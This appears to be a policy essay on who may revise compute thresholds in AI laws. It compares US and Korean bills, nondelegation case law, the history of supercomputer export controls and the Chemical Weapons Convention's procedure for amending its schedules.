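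The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that could have overridden the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, with four other representatives, introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

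Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold, along with the revenue and spending thresholds that decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The text gives the Under Secretary no power to lower any of them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase would go through public notice and comment and take effect at least 180 days later.

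The Under Secretary can only raise the threshold, even if the criteria for setting it support a lower one. Under those criteria, the Under Secretary must set the threshold where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of better algorithms. If tests found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could help build a biological weapon, the criteria would support a lower threshold, but only Congress could lower it. The Under Secretary could still tighten the rules for developers already above the threshold, because the bill provides for a yearly review of the minimum requirements for their safety plans.

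The July text misprints the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as "10✖26", which is 260 and would cover every trained model. An official who can only raise the threshold could correct that error, but not one that made the threshold too high, such as an extra zero in the exponent.

Industry usually wants a higher threshold, so a regulator that can only raise it has discretion where lobbying is most likely to succeed. Still, a raise-only power sensibly lets the law cover many models at first and the regulator exempt those that turn out to be harmless, without waiting for Congress. This power suits a trigger, where the main problem is a growing number of ordinary models above the threshold.

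| Measure | Starting number | Who may change it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, rescinded | 10^26 | Commerce Secretary | After consulting other officials |
| SB 1047, vetoed | 10^26 and $100 million | Government Operations Agency, compute only | Yearly regulations that a board approves |
| SB 53, in force | 10^26 | California's legislature | A new law, after expert recommendations |
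| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Congress | Joint resolution on the Energy Secretary's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Regulation, with 180 days' delay |

### Limiting the speed of progress

Two newer bills would give regulators more power over the models themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A threshold matters less under such a system because it only determines who must apply, after which the regulator judges each model on its own evidence.

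The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, could limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, or the "inputs" used to build them. It could also require set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

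This bill comes closer than any other American bill to letting a technical body set a prohibition line. Because compute is an input to training, CAISI could in effect cap a company's training runs and later change the cap without asking Congress. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes." The penalties the sponsors describe are civil.

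If CAISI let a company double the compute of its largest run each year, and better methods also made each FLOP ten times as effective, effective compute would grow 20-fold. A bound on the rate of capability growth would cover both effects, and because it limits a rate, no one would have to revise it each time algorithms improved.

But it would be much harder to apply. If Ho and colleagues' estimates are right, better algorithms alone would sustain a little over half the recent pace of improvement, so a bound at half that pace would leave no room for larger training runs. And because tests come only after training, CAISI would probably need to convert the bound into a compute figure in advance.

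The power rests on the recent idea of pacing, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a given jurisdiction. They wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI. They think domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and steal. That seems plausible for a while, though the effect would fade as Chinese developers improved their own methods.

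Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models. Until the rest of the act took effect, the government could stop a model but could not set its rate of progress.

### What the Constitution requires of a delegation

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give it away. In practice the doctrine is lenient. Congress may let others fill in the details of a law if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them, a phrase from *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). The law in that case let the President change import duties by up to half, after an expert commission investigated, to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle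 only in 1935, in two cases about Depression-era industrial policy.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most useful recent case for AI thresholds because it concerned a number that officials revise four times a year. Telephone companies pay a percentage of certain revenues into a fund that subsidises services in poor and rural areas. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to raise a "sufficient" amount and described the fund's purpose, but set no rate or ceiling. A private company forecasts the costs, the FCC uses the forecast to calculate the percentage, and the figure counts as approved unless the FCC acts within 14 days.

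In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the funding system for universal telephone and internet service by six votes to three. It asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and it didn't require a numerical limit. It accepted a private company's role in forecasting the fund's needs because the FCC keeps control and can reject the forecast. An AI law could similarly let outside experts work out a new compute threshold and an official adopt it, even by letting a deadline pass. Under the EU's *Meroni* case, too, the legal risk comes from letting an outside body make the final choice.

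*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But they must respect a statute that expressly lets an agency define a term or fill in details, as long as the agency stays within the statute's limits.

A clause allowing an agency to change 10^26 to another number is safe from *Loper Bright*. An agency that only enforced a statutory threshold of 10^26 could not regulate a smaller model by arguing that it was "frontier" in spirit. It also could not safely count computation used to run a model as training unless Congress let it revise the counting rules. The FRONTIER Act avoids one such dispute by explicitly counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

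Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear statutory language to exercise a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the EPA from pushing power stations away from coal under a vague clause. An agency couldn't use a general consumer safety law to ban large training runs, for example. The SAFE AI Act's clause on rates of growth is unusually direct, which should help it meet this requirement.

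### An agency that could lower a criminal ban

No American bill yet would make it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and let an agency lower that limit. The closest precedent for such a law is *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a stimulant known as Euphoria. The Drug Enforcement Administration, rather than Congress, had banned the drug under a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the most restricted list when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

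The Toubys argued that Congress must give more detailed instructions when an official's decision creates a crime. The justices unanimously upheld the law without deciding that question, because they found that its limits on the Attorney General would satisfy even a stricter test. The Attorney General had to consider the drug's history of abuse, how widespread the abuse was and the risk to public health, and had to publish 30 days' notice. The order expired after a year, with a possible six-month extension. Congress has since lengthened the initial period to two years and the extension to one year. A defendant could still challenge the order at trial.

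An AI law could copy these conditions. It could let the agency lower the limit for a year if tests showed that smaller runs could produce a specified danger. The agency would first have to weigh the severity of the danger, how reliably the tests showed it, and the burden on lawful research. Courts would probably uphold such a law. They would be much more likely to strike down a law that let the agency lower the limit whenever it thought this wise, since *Touby* left open whether Congress must give agencies stricter guidance when their rules carry criminal penalties.

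There is a good argument for treating training limits differently from drug bans. Temporary drug bans usually cover substances with hardly any lawful market, while a tenfold cut in a training limit could stop the main work of some of the country's largest companies. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court said Congress must give more guidance when it grants more sweeping power. Yet it unanimously upheld the power to set national air quality limits, which also affect the whole economy, under an instruction to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The size of the AI industry therefore probably doesn't rule out the delegation, but it is a reason to write the criteria carefully.

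Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research* and favor a stricter nondelegation doctrine. One of them, Neil Gorsuch, had argued in an earlier case that Congress may still make a rule depend on facts that officials find. If his view prevailed, Congress's safest choice would be to enact a formula linking the limit to algorithmic efficiency and have the agency only measure that efficiency, though defendants would certainly contest it.

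If an agency lowers a threshold, the government can't punish a developer for a run that ended before the change took effect, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The lower threshold could apply to a run still in progress, since continuing would be new conduct, but the developer would need fair warning. The thirty-day notice period in *Touby* would give that warning, but also time to evade the change. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so a developer could complete two runs of that size before a threshold prohibiting them took effect. To prevent this, Congress would need to let the agency pause large runs during the notice period, subject to quick review by a judge.

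A treaty body would face another obstacle. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances had made after the United States joined, partly because treating those decisions as law would raise a nondelegation problem. So if the Director-General in MIRI's proposed treaty lowered the cap, the change would bind the United States as a treaty party but would not make violations a crime under American law. Congress could close this gap by requiring an agency to issue a matching rule. Drug law already works this way, since the Attorney General must list a drug without making the usual findings when a treaty obliges the United States to control it.

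### Should the experts only advise?

Laws such as SB 53, which allow only recommendations for changing a threshold, have several advantages. Elected legislators remain responsible for deciding whom the law burdens, companies can read the number in the statute, and nobody can sue over whether an agency exceeded its powers. The industry also has less reason to capture the advisers. Recommendations are also easier to accept politically, as the removal of the Attorney General's power from SB 53 suggests.

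The weakness of relying on expert advice is that a legislature can ignore it for years. In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. The US Sentencing Commission, an expert body that writes sentencing guidelines, tried to remove the disparity from the guidelines in 1995, but Congress blocked the change. The commission then recommended changing the statute in 1997, 2002 and 2007. Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams in 2010. In this case delay kept a harsh rule in place, but a ban on AI training would get weaker every year that legislators did nothing.

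Critics of the industry also want more than advice. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Their argument is more about who makes the rules than who revises a threshold.

Congress can't let one chamber block a new threshold, as the EU's compromise does. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let either house cancel an immigration decision, because Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. Congress can overturn a regulation that way, but the President, whose own administration usually wrote the regulation, can veto the measure. Congress therefore has less control over an agency's threshold than the European Parliament has, unless it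 requires its own approval in advance, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does.

The Sentencing Commission's ordinary procedure is a better model. The commission submits changes to its guidelines by 1 May, and they take effect on 1 November unless Congress passes a law to stop them. The Supreme Court upheld the commission against a nondelegation challenge in 1989. Under a similar procedure for compute, an expert agency would propose a number, Congress would have six months to object while developers prepared, and the number would take effect unless Congress blocked it. This would still be slow for a ban if progress is tenfold a year, so the agency would also need a temporary emergency power. Such a power can push legislators to act. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all close chemical relatives of fentanyl, and Congress extended the ban repeatedly before making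 it permanent in July 2025.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute exceeds an amount set by presidential decree. The decree sets the amount at 10^26 FLOP, the same number used in the United States, and adds criteria about how advanced and how risky the system is. To change the amount, the science ministry drafts an amendment, publishes it for comment, normally for at least 40 days, and sends it through legal review to the cabinet and the President, without a vote in the National Assembly.

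South Korea's President and cabinet can lower the number by decree as easily as they can raise it. A change could take a few months, which is faster than in California and probably about as fast as in the EU once the EU's drafting time is included. But a decree alone would not be enough for a ban with criminal penalties. South Korea's constitution requires an act to define specifically what it leaves to a decree, and the Constitutional Court applies that rule more strictly to crimes. The legislature would therefore probably have to put at least the criteria for the limit into the act itself.

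## Computer export controls since the 1990s

American export controls provide the longest record of officials revising a compute threshold. Since the early 1990s the Commerce Department has required companies to get a licence before selling the fastest computers to certain countries, and successive presidents have decided how fast a computer must be to need one. Like the thresholds in the previous section, this one triggers regulation, but it measures a machine's speed rather than the total computation in a training run. Between 1994 and 2002 the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold without a vote in Congress.

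### What the line measured

The controls rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated the rating with a formula that depended mostly on processor clock speed. An Intel 386, a common personal computer chip of the late 1980s, rated about 6 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and that most new desktop computers in 2004 rated 6,000 to 12,000.

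The controls were meant to keep powerful computers from rival states that might use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or manage a battlefield. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences. Most of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia needed them only above 10,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan were among the 50 countries in tier 3, which had stricter limits. Sales to tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea were essentially prohibited.

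Licence applications were seldom refused. In fiscal year 1995 the Commerce Department approved 395 and denied one, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Once the 1996 limits applied, approvals fell to 42 a year.

The table follows the line for tier 3, which caused most of the argument.

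| Announced | Licence line, in MTOPS | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 195 → 1,500, before the tiers existed | New technology and wider uses |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 1,500 → 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Machines of up to 7,000 would be on sale worldwide by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 2,000 → 6,500 military; 7,000 → 12,300 civilian | Very rapid technological change |
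| February 2000 | 12,300 → 20,000 civilian | The same |
| August 2000 | 20,000 → 28,000, now for all buyers | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 28,000 → 85,000 | Hardware was becoming impossible to control |
| January 2002 | 85,000 → 190,000 | 32-processor servers would soon be widely available |
| February 2006 | 190,000 → 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | The old formula was obsolete, and foreign clusters matched lower levels |

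The civilian threshold stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in thirty months. No president lowered it. Over the whole period to 2002 it grew about 2.4-fold a year, so officials can evidently raise a compute threshold at roughly the speed an AI threshold would need.

### Congress's waiting period

After the 1996 change, exporters sold computers to China and Russia without licenses, and Congress intervened. Seventeen of the computers went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

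A law of November 1997, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the seller had to apply for a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but the increase took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable machines, every potential military use of the machines, and how those uses would affect national security.

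The waiting period applied only to this notification level, and the President could still raise the licence threshold immediately. For example, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) carried out the August 2000 increase and took effect on 13 October. From that day an American company could sell a 25,000-MTOPS server to a Chinese bank without a licence. Until 26 February 2001, however, the old notification level of 12,500 MTOPS still applied, so the company had to give notice and wait ten days for any objection. The waiting period therefore gave the security agencies a few more months to check individual sales without delaying the increase for everyone else.

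Nor did it slow the next one. The White House announced the August 2000 increase on 3 August, eleven days before the notification level from February's increase took effect. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. President Clinton sent his next report on 19 January 2001, his last full day in office, so the new notification level of 28,000 lasted only 22 days before 85,000 replaced it on 20 March, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) records. (The Bureau of Export Administration had taken this name in 2002.)

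A delay that didn't end in a vote seems to have been a weak check. Congress could have used those months to pass a law against an increase, but it never did. It still cared about the 1997 requirements, and when some members tried to repeal them in May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 to keep them.

### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed these increases several times and each time found the justification inadequate. The 1996 increase relied mainly on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled, but GAO found no empirical evidence for this. The government had also asked the researchers to assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, but they could not because the government did not collect the necessary information. Officials then set the threshold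 for military users at 2,000 MTOPS, a level the study had called uncontrollable, and could not explain to GAO why.

The 1997 law was supposed to improve this but didn't. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) compared the President's August 2000 report justifying a new limit with a study the Defense Department already had. The study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report covered only 22 of them. The new limit was 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 that companies expected their next machines to reach. The President's report also did not mention that people had already linked ordinary computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, which made the limit on single machines rather pointless.

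GAO's review of the 2002 increase is the most damaging. The President's report named ten companies that would be making 32-processor servers with Intel's new Itanium chip by early 2002. *Export Controls* (2002) reports that GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, partly because there was little demand for such powerful servers. Officials had taken the forecast from an August 2001 letter by the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group co-chaired by a Unisys executive.

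Commerce could have checked the forecast by running a foreign availability assessment, its formal procedure for finding out what buyers can get elsewhere, but senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources. Defense officials said that the administration had based the figure of 190,000 on the market and on what it thought it could control, rather than on military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

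GAO recommended several times that the executive branch properly assess the security effects, but no administration did. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO still could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they considered. GAO concluded that the executive branch had revised the threshold "on several occasions without adequate justification".

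### Industry's case and the government's reply

Computer makers argued that the thresholds kept covering ordinary computers, and the figures support them. The fastest mass-market chip in August 2000 was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. If the notification threshold had stayed at 2,000, a company would have had to notify the Commerce Department and wait ten days for objections before selling a good single-chip personal computer to an Indian university. If the civilian licence threshold had stayed at 7,000, many desktops sold in 2004 would have needed a licence for China.

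Companies also argued that foreign rivals would take the sales they lost, and that export profits paid for the research that kept the United States ahead. These arguments were weaker. In 1998 GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and that the few serious competitors, mostly Japanese, faced similar controls. American exports of computers and components to China were also modest, at $780 million in 2004, or about 3% of the industry's exports, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. But industry representatives told Defense officials that China was the market that mattered in the long term, so sales at the time probably understate what companies had at stake.

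The Commerce Department rejected GAO's findings. In 1998 it defended the new policy as a replacement for "a relic of the Cold War". In 2002 it denied that the industry letter alone had prompted the latest increase and pointed out that most of the countries that coordinate export controls wanted to drop the limits on computers. GAO replied that the officials who wrote the justification had confirmed that the letter prompted the increase.

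The State Department's answer was more persuasive. It accepted that the justification had gaps, but argued that they did not matter because clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. Most weapons calculations would run on uncontrolled machines, though a little more slowly, and the American nuclear laboratories were moving to clusters. Within the Defense Department, the science and technology security offices agreed with State, but the intelligence agency thought that countries such as China still had serious trouble building and running clusters.

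### Obsolete line or captured regulator?

There was strong evidence for raising the threshold but poor evidence for any particular new level. GAO called the control system ineffective in 2000. Nobody seriously defended the old thresholds, and keeping them would have required the government to license ordinary office computers.

The export control threshold set in August 2000 treated an eight-processor machine as ordinary. By 2002 a single Itanium chip was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, so the same standard would have put the threshold at roughly 50,000. The administration chose 190,000 because it now treated a 32-processor server as ordinary, relying on statements from companies that hoped to sell such servers. By this rough calculation, the change in what officials considered ordinary made the threshold nearly four times as high as faster chips alone would have.

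This looks more like dependence on one source of information than like bribery or bullying. The regulator had a legal duty to write about a sales forecast but no staff to check one, so it copied what the companies sent. An AI technical body could end up in the same position. A budget for independent measurement might protect it better than conflict-of-interest rules.

The licence threshold also changed purpose without anyone deciding that it should. It was first based on an estimate of which computers were dangerous, and later on which were too common to control. The two estimates soon differed widely. In April 2001 the Energy Department concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, but by then the licence threshold was 85,000 MTOPS.

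A body that sets a cap on AI training would face the same choice between basing it on what the body can still control and basing it on what is dangerous. As chips get cheaper, the first approach will raise the cap and the second will lower it. Drafters who want the cap based on danger should write that into the law, because officials who could choose between the two in the 1990s chose the first, which was easier to assess.

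### Replacing the unit

Presidents changed the threshold eight times in twelve years, counting the switch to a new unit, but that switch took more than a decade. The Stanford study had already called the old unit, MTOPS, a poor benchmark in 1995. By 2000, government experts and industry agreed that it no longer measured performance properly, because it ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory and how well its processors communicated. Two machines with the same real performance could therefore get different ratings.

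Changing the unit was hard partly because Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 law. The Commerce Department cited this in 2002 as a reason for keeping MTOPS. GAO agreed that the legal problem was real but thought the executive branch could have asked Congress to fix it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance on 24 April 2006. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic, on numbers of 64 bits or more, because MTOPS also counted shorter operations, which could make a cheap chip look twice as capable as it was. The formula multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and suited much military work, and 0.3 for other processors.

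The limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations a second, allowed a vector machine about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary cluster 2.5 trillion, because the two were weighted differently. Officials could have tripled the allowance for vector machines by changing their weight, without touching the limit. The same could happen under AI proposals that weight operations by precision, so a treaty should protect its counting rules as strongly as the limit itself.

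The 2006 formula suited weapons simulation, but it leaves out low-precision arithmetic, which modern AI training mostly relies on. The United States therefore had to create another measure when it began to restrict AI chips in 2022.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The American threshold also had to fit an international one. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, where any member could veto another's sale. CoCom ended in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members, 33 at first and now 42, including Russia, keep a common list of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. They change the list by consensus, normally at a meeting each December, and each state then writes the changes into its own law.

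| | American licence line, 1996–2006 | Wassenaar list |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | Four departments, sometimes after a request from industry | Any member state |
| Who decides on it? | The President | All members, by consensus |
| How long does it take? | Weeks for the licence line; 180 days, later 60, for the notification level | About a year, then months for each state to adopt it |
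| What if they fail to agree? | The old level applies | The old list applies |
| Can a state opt out? | Does not apply | In effect yes, since each state decides on its own licences |

The arrangement did not stop the United States from raising its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, while the Wassenaar figure was still 28,000. Other members complained because American companies could now sell machines that many of their own companies needed a licence to sell. In December 2002 the members raised the common figure to 190,000 as well. Similarly, in 1993 the United States had raised a threshold it had agreed with Japan, going to 2,000 MTOPS, while Japan, under protest, went only to 1,500.

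Because changes to the list required consensus, any one of the more than thirty member governments could also keep a control in place. In December 2001 the European Union proposed dropping the MTOPS limit, and most members wanted to end computer controls entirely. The United States refused, partly because a 1997 US law required the MTOPS measure.

When the members did agree, the process was reasonably quick. The United States proposed the new formula in April 2005, and the others accepted it that December. National adoption was often slower. Members agreed to raise the computer limit again in December 2009, but the President did not send Congress the required report until 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Because the limit mostly needed raising, the fourteen-month delay cost some companies sales. A similar delay in tightening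 a ban would have left the weaker version in force for another fourteen months.

### Deadlock and the parallel lists

Consensus became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. At the time, Western governments wanted to control quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines, but the yearly meetings produced only modest changes. Those governments blamed Russia for blocking most proposals for new controls.

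Several governments got around the deadlock by adopting matching national lists. Spain, the Netherlands, France, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan issued their own controls between 2023 and 2024. The United States followed in September 2024 with a rule on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and the technology for the newest transistors. The rule let exporters ship these goods without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes such cooperation among small groups of like-minded states as a recent development in a much longer history.

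The European Commission did the same in September 2025, when it used a delegated act to add items to the EU's common list that most Wassenaar members supported but Wassenaar had not formally adopted.

Governments acted quickly through the parallel lists, but less openly. Several countries set the same threshold for quantum computers, which starts at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and includes limits on the error rate. Governments published the threshold but declined to explain the science behind it, so companies and researchers could not predict the next rule.

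Export controls need only the agreement of the states that make the goods. A few allies make nearly all the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so they can go ahead without Russia. This way out of a deadlock would not work for a cap on training, which has to bind the states that train the models. If China or the United States blocked a revision under MIRI's November agreement, the other could lower its own limit, but no group of like-minded states could lower the limit for the one that refused.

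### Chips, and then model weights

The United States has since tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, a policy that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces to 2018. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set two limits for AI chips, one on processing performance and one on how fast chips exchange data with each other. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it sold legally in China. They computed about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly.

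In October 2023 the US Commerce Department replaced its year-old limit on chip-to-chip data transfer with one on performance per unit of chip area, which covered Nvidia's A800 and H800. This is one of the few cases where officials tightened a compute threshold, and it took them a year even though they needed no treaty partner's agreement and no vote. Meanwhile Chinese companies bought the chips in large numbers, and DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

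In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, and it sorted countries into three groups and limited how much AI computing power the middle group could import. It also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which can be used to run a copy of the model.

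The rule would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure from Executive Order 14110, with exceptions for trusted recipients in 18 allied countries and territories. It exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open models improved, older closed models would have dropped out of the controls without any official having to act.

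This adjustment automatically applied the main argument of the 1990s, that it makes little sense to license something anybody can get elsewhere. In 2000 the Sandia National Laboratory had suggested a similar index for computers, under which the government would check every six months which chips had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their performance. Such an index would have made the 2002 mistake harder to make, because it relied on actual sales, not forecasts.

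The adjustment had two weaknesses. Officials would have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, which is much harder than counting computation. Any developer, including a Chinese company whose access to American models the rule was meant to limit, could also have loosened the controls for everyone by releasing a strong open model. The same mechanism would be perverse in a prohibition, because publishing a dangerous model would cause more models like it to be permitted.

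Nobody ever had to comply with the threshold for model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it placed in the middle group. The department promised a replacement, but that day it issued only guidance on chips, including a warning against using Huawei's Ascend processors.

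The next major change, in January 2026, loosened the controls. The department began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chips were below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. President Trump had announced the decision in December, on condition that the American government receive 25% of the proceeds. Neither the 2025 guidance nor the 2026 rule set a new threshold for model weights, so the government was still regulating the speed of hardware, as it had in the 1990s.

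## The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an outright ban, unlike export controls on computers, which mostly decided which sales needed a licence. The convention has been in force since April 1997 and now has 193 member states, which can change its annex of listed chemicals without ratifying the change. They first did so after a 2018 attack in England with an unlisted nerve agent, and the change took 600 days from proposal to entry into force.

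### What a listing adds to the ban

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the model for the agency in MIRI's book, runs the treaty from The Hague. The treaty's annex sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that also have peaceful uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses on a large scale. Each schedule lists toxic chemicals in one part and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, in another.

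A listing mainly determines how closely inspectors watch a chemical. A state that makes a Schedule 1 chemical must describe the facility to the OPCW, declare its plans every year and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt. The treaty also allows each state at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

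The treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so a chemical can be an illegal weapon without appearing in any schedule. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and its types and quantities fit that use. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The schedules include a warning, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

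Chlorine is on no schedule, yet its use as a weapon in Syria broke the treaty, as Chemistry World points out. The ban therefore applies even when the schedules are out of date, but monitoring suffers, because nobody has to declare stocks of an unlisted nerve agent and inspectors have no routine reason to look for them.

### Article XV and its deadlines

Ordinary amendments to the treaty are very hard to make. At least a third of the members must support discussing one, and a special conference must then adopt it by a majority of all members with no vote against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it before it takes effect.

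The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a simpler route in its fourth and fifth paragraphs. This route covers every change to the schedules, and changes to most other parts of the annexes if they are purely administrative or technical. It has six steps:

1. Any member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it.
2. The Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days of receiving it.
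3. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days. It needs a two-thirds majority of all its members.
4. All member states then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. If any state objects, the Conference of all the members decides at its next session, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds of those present and voting.
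6. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

If nobody objects, the procedure takes at most about 360 days, with 90 for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force. The Director-General's 60 days for the evaluation fall inside the Council's 90, at least as the OPCW applied the rules in 2018. If the Council's period began only when the evaluation arrived, the total would be 420 days. If anyone objects, the change must wait for the next Conference, which normally meets once a year, so a disputed change could take about two years.

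If no state objects, the Council's recommendation to adopt or reject a change stands. A single state's objection to either recommendation sends the proposal to the Conference. One state can therefore delay a change but not veto it, and once a change takes effect, a member can opt out only by leaving the treaty. The article also sets a deadline for objections and a date on which a change becomes binding, rules that MIRI's November agreement lacks.

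But Article XV has no emergency route. A new entry can't apply provisionally while states consider it, although the Council and the Conference could agree to shorten the final 180-day period.

### Salisbury and the rival proposals

The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks ("newcomers") during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and publicising a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the agents' structures in a 2008 book, but no government proposed adding them to the treaty's schedules until ten years later.

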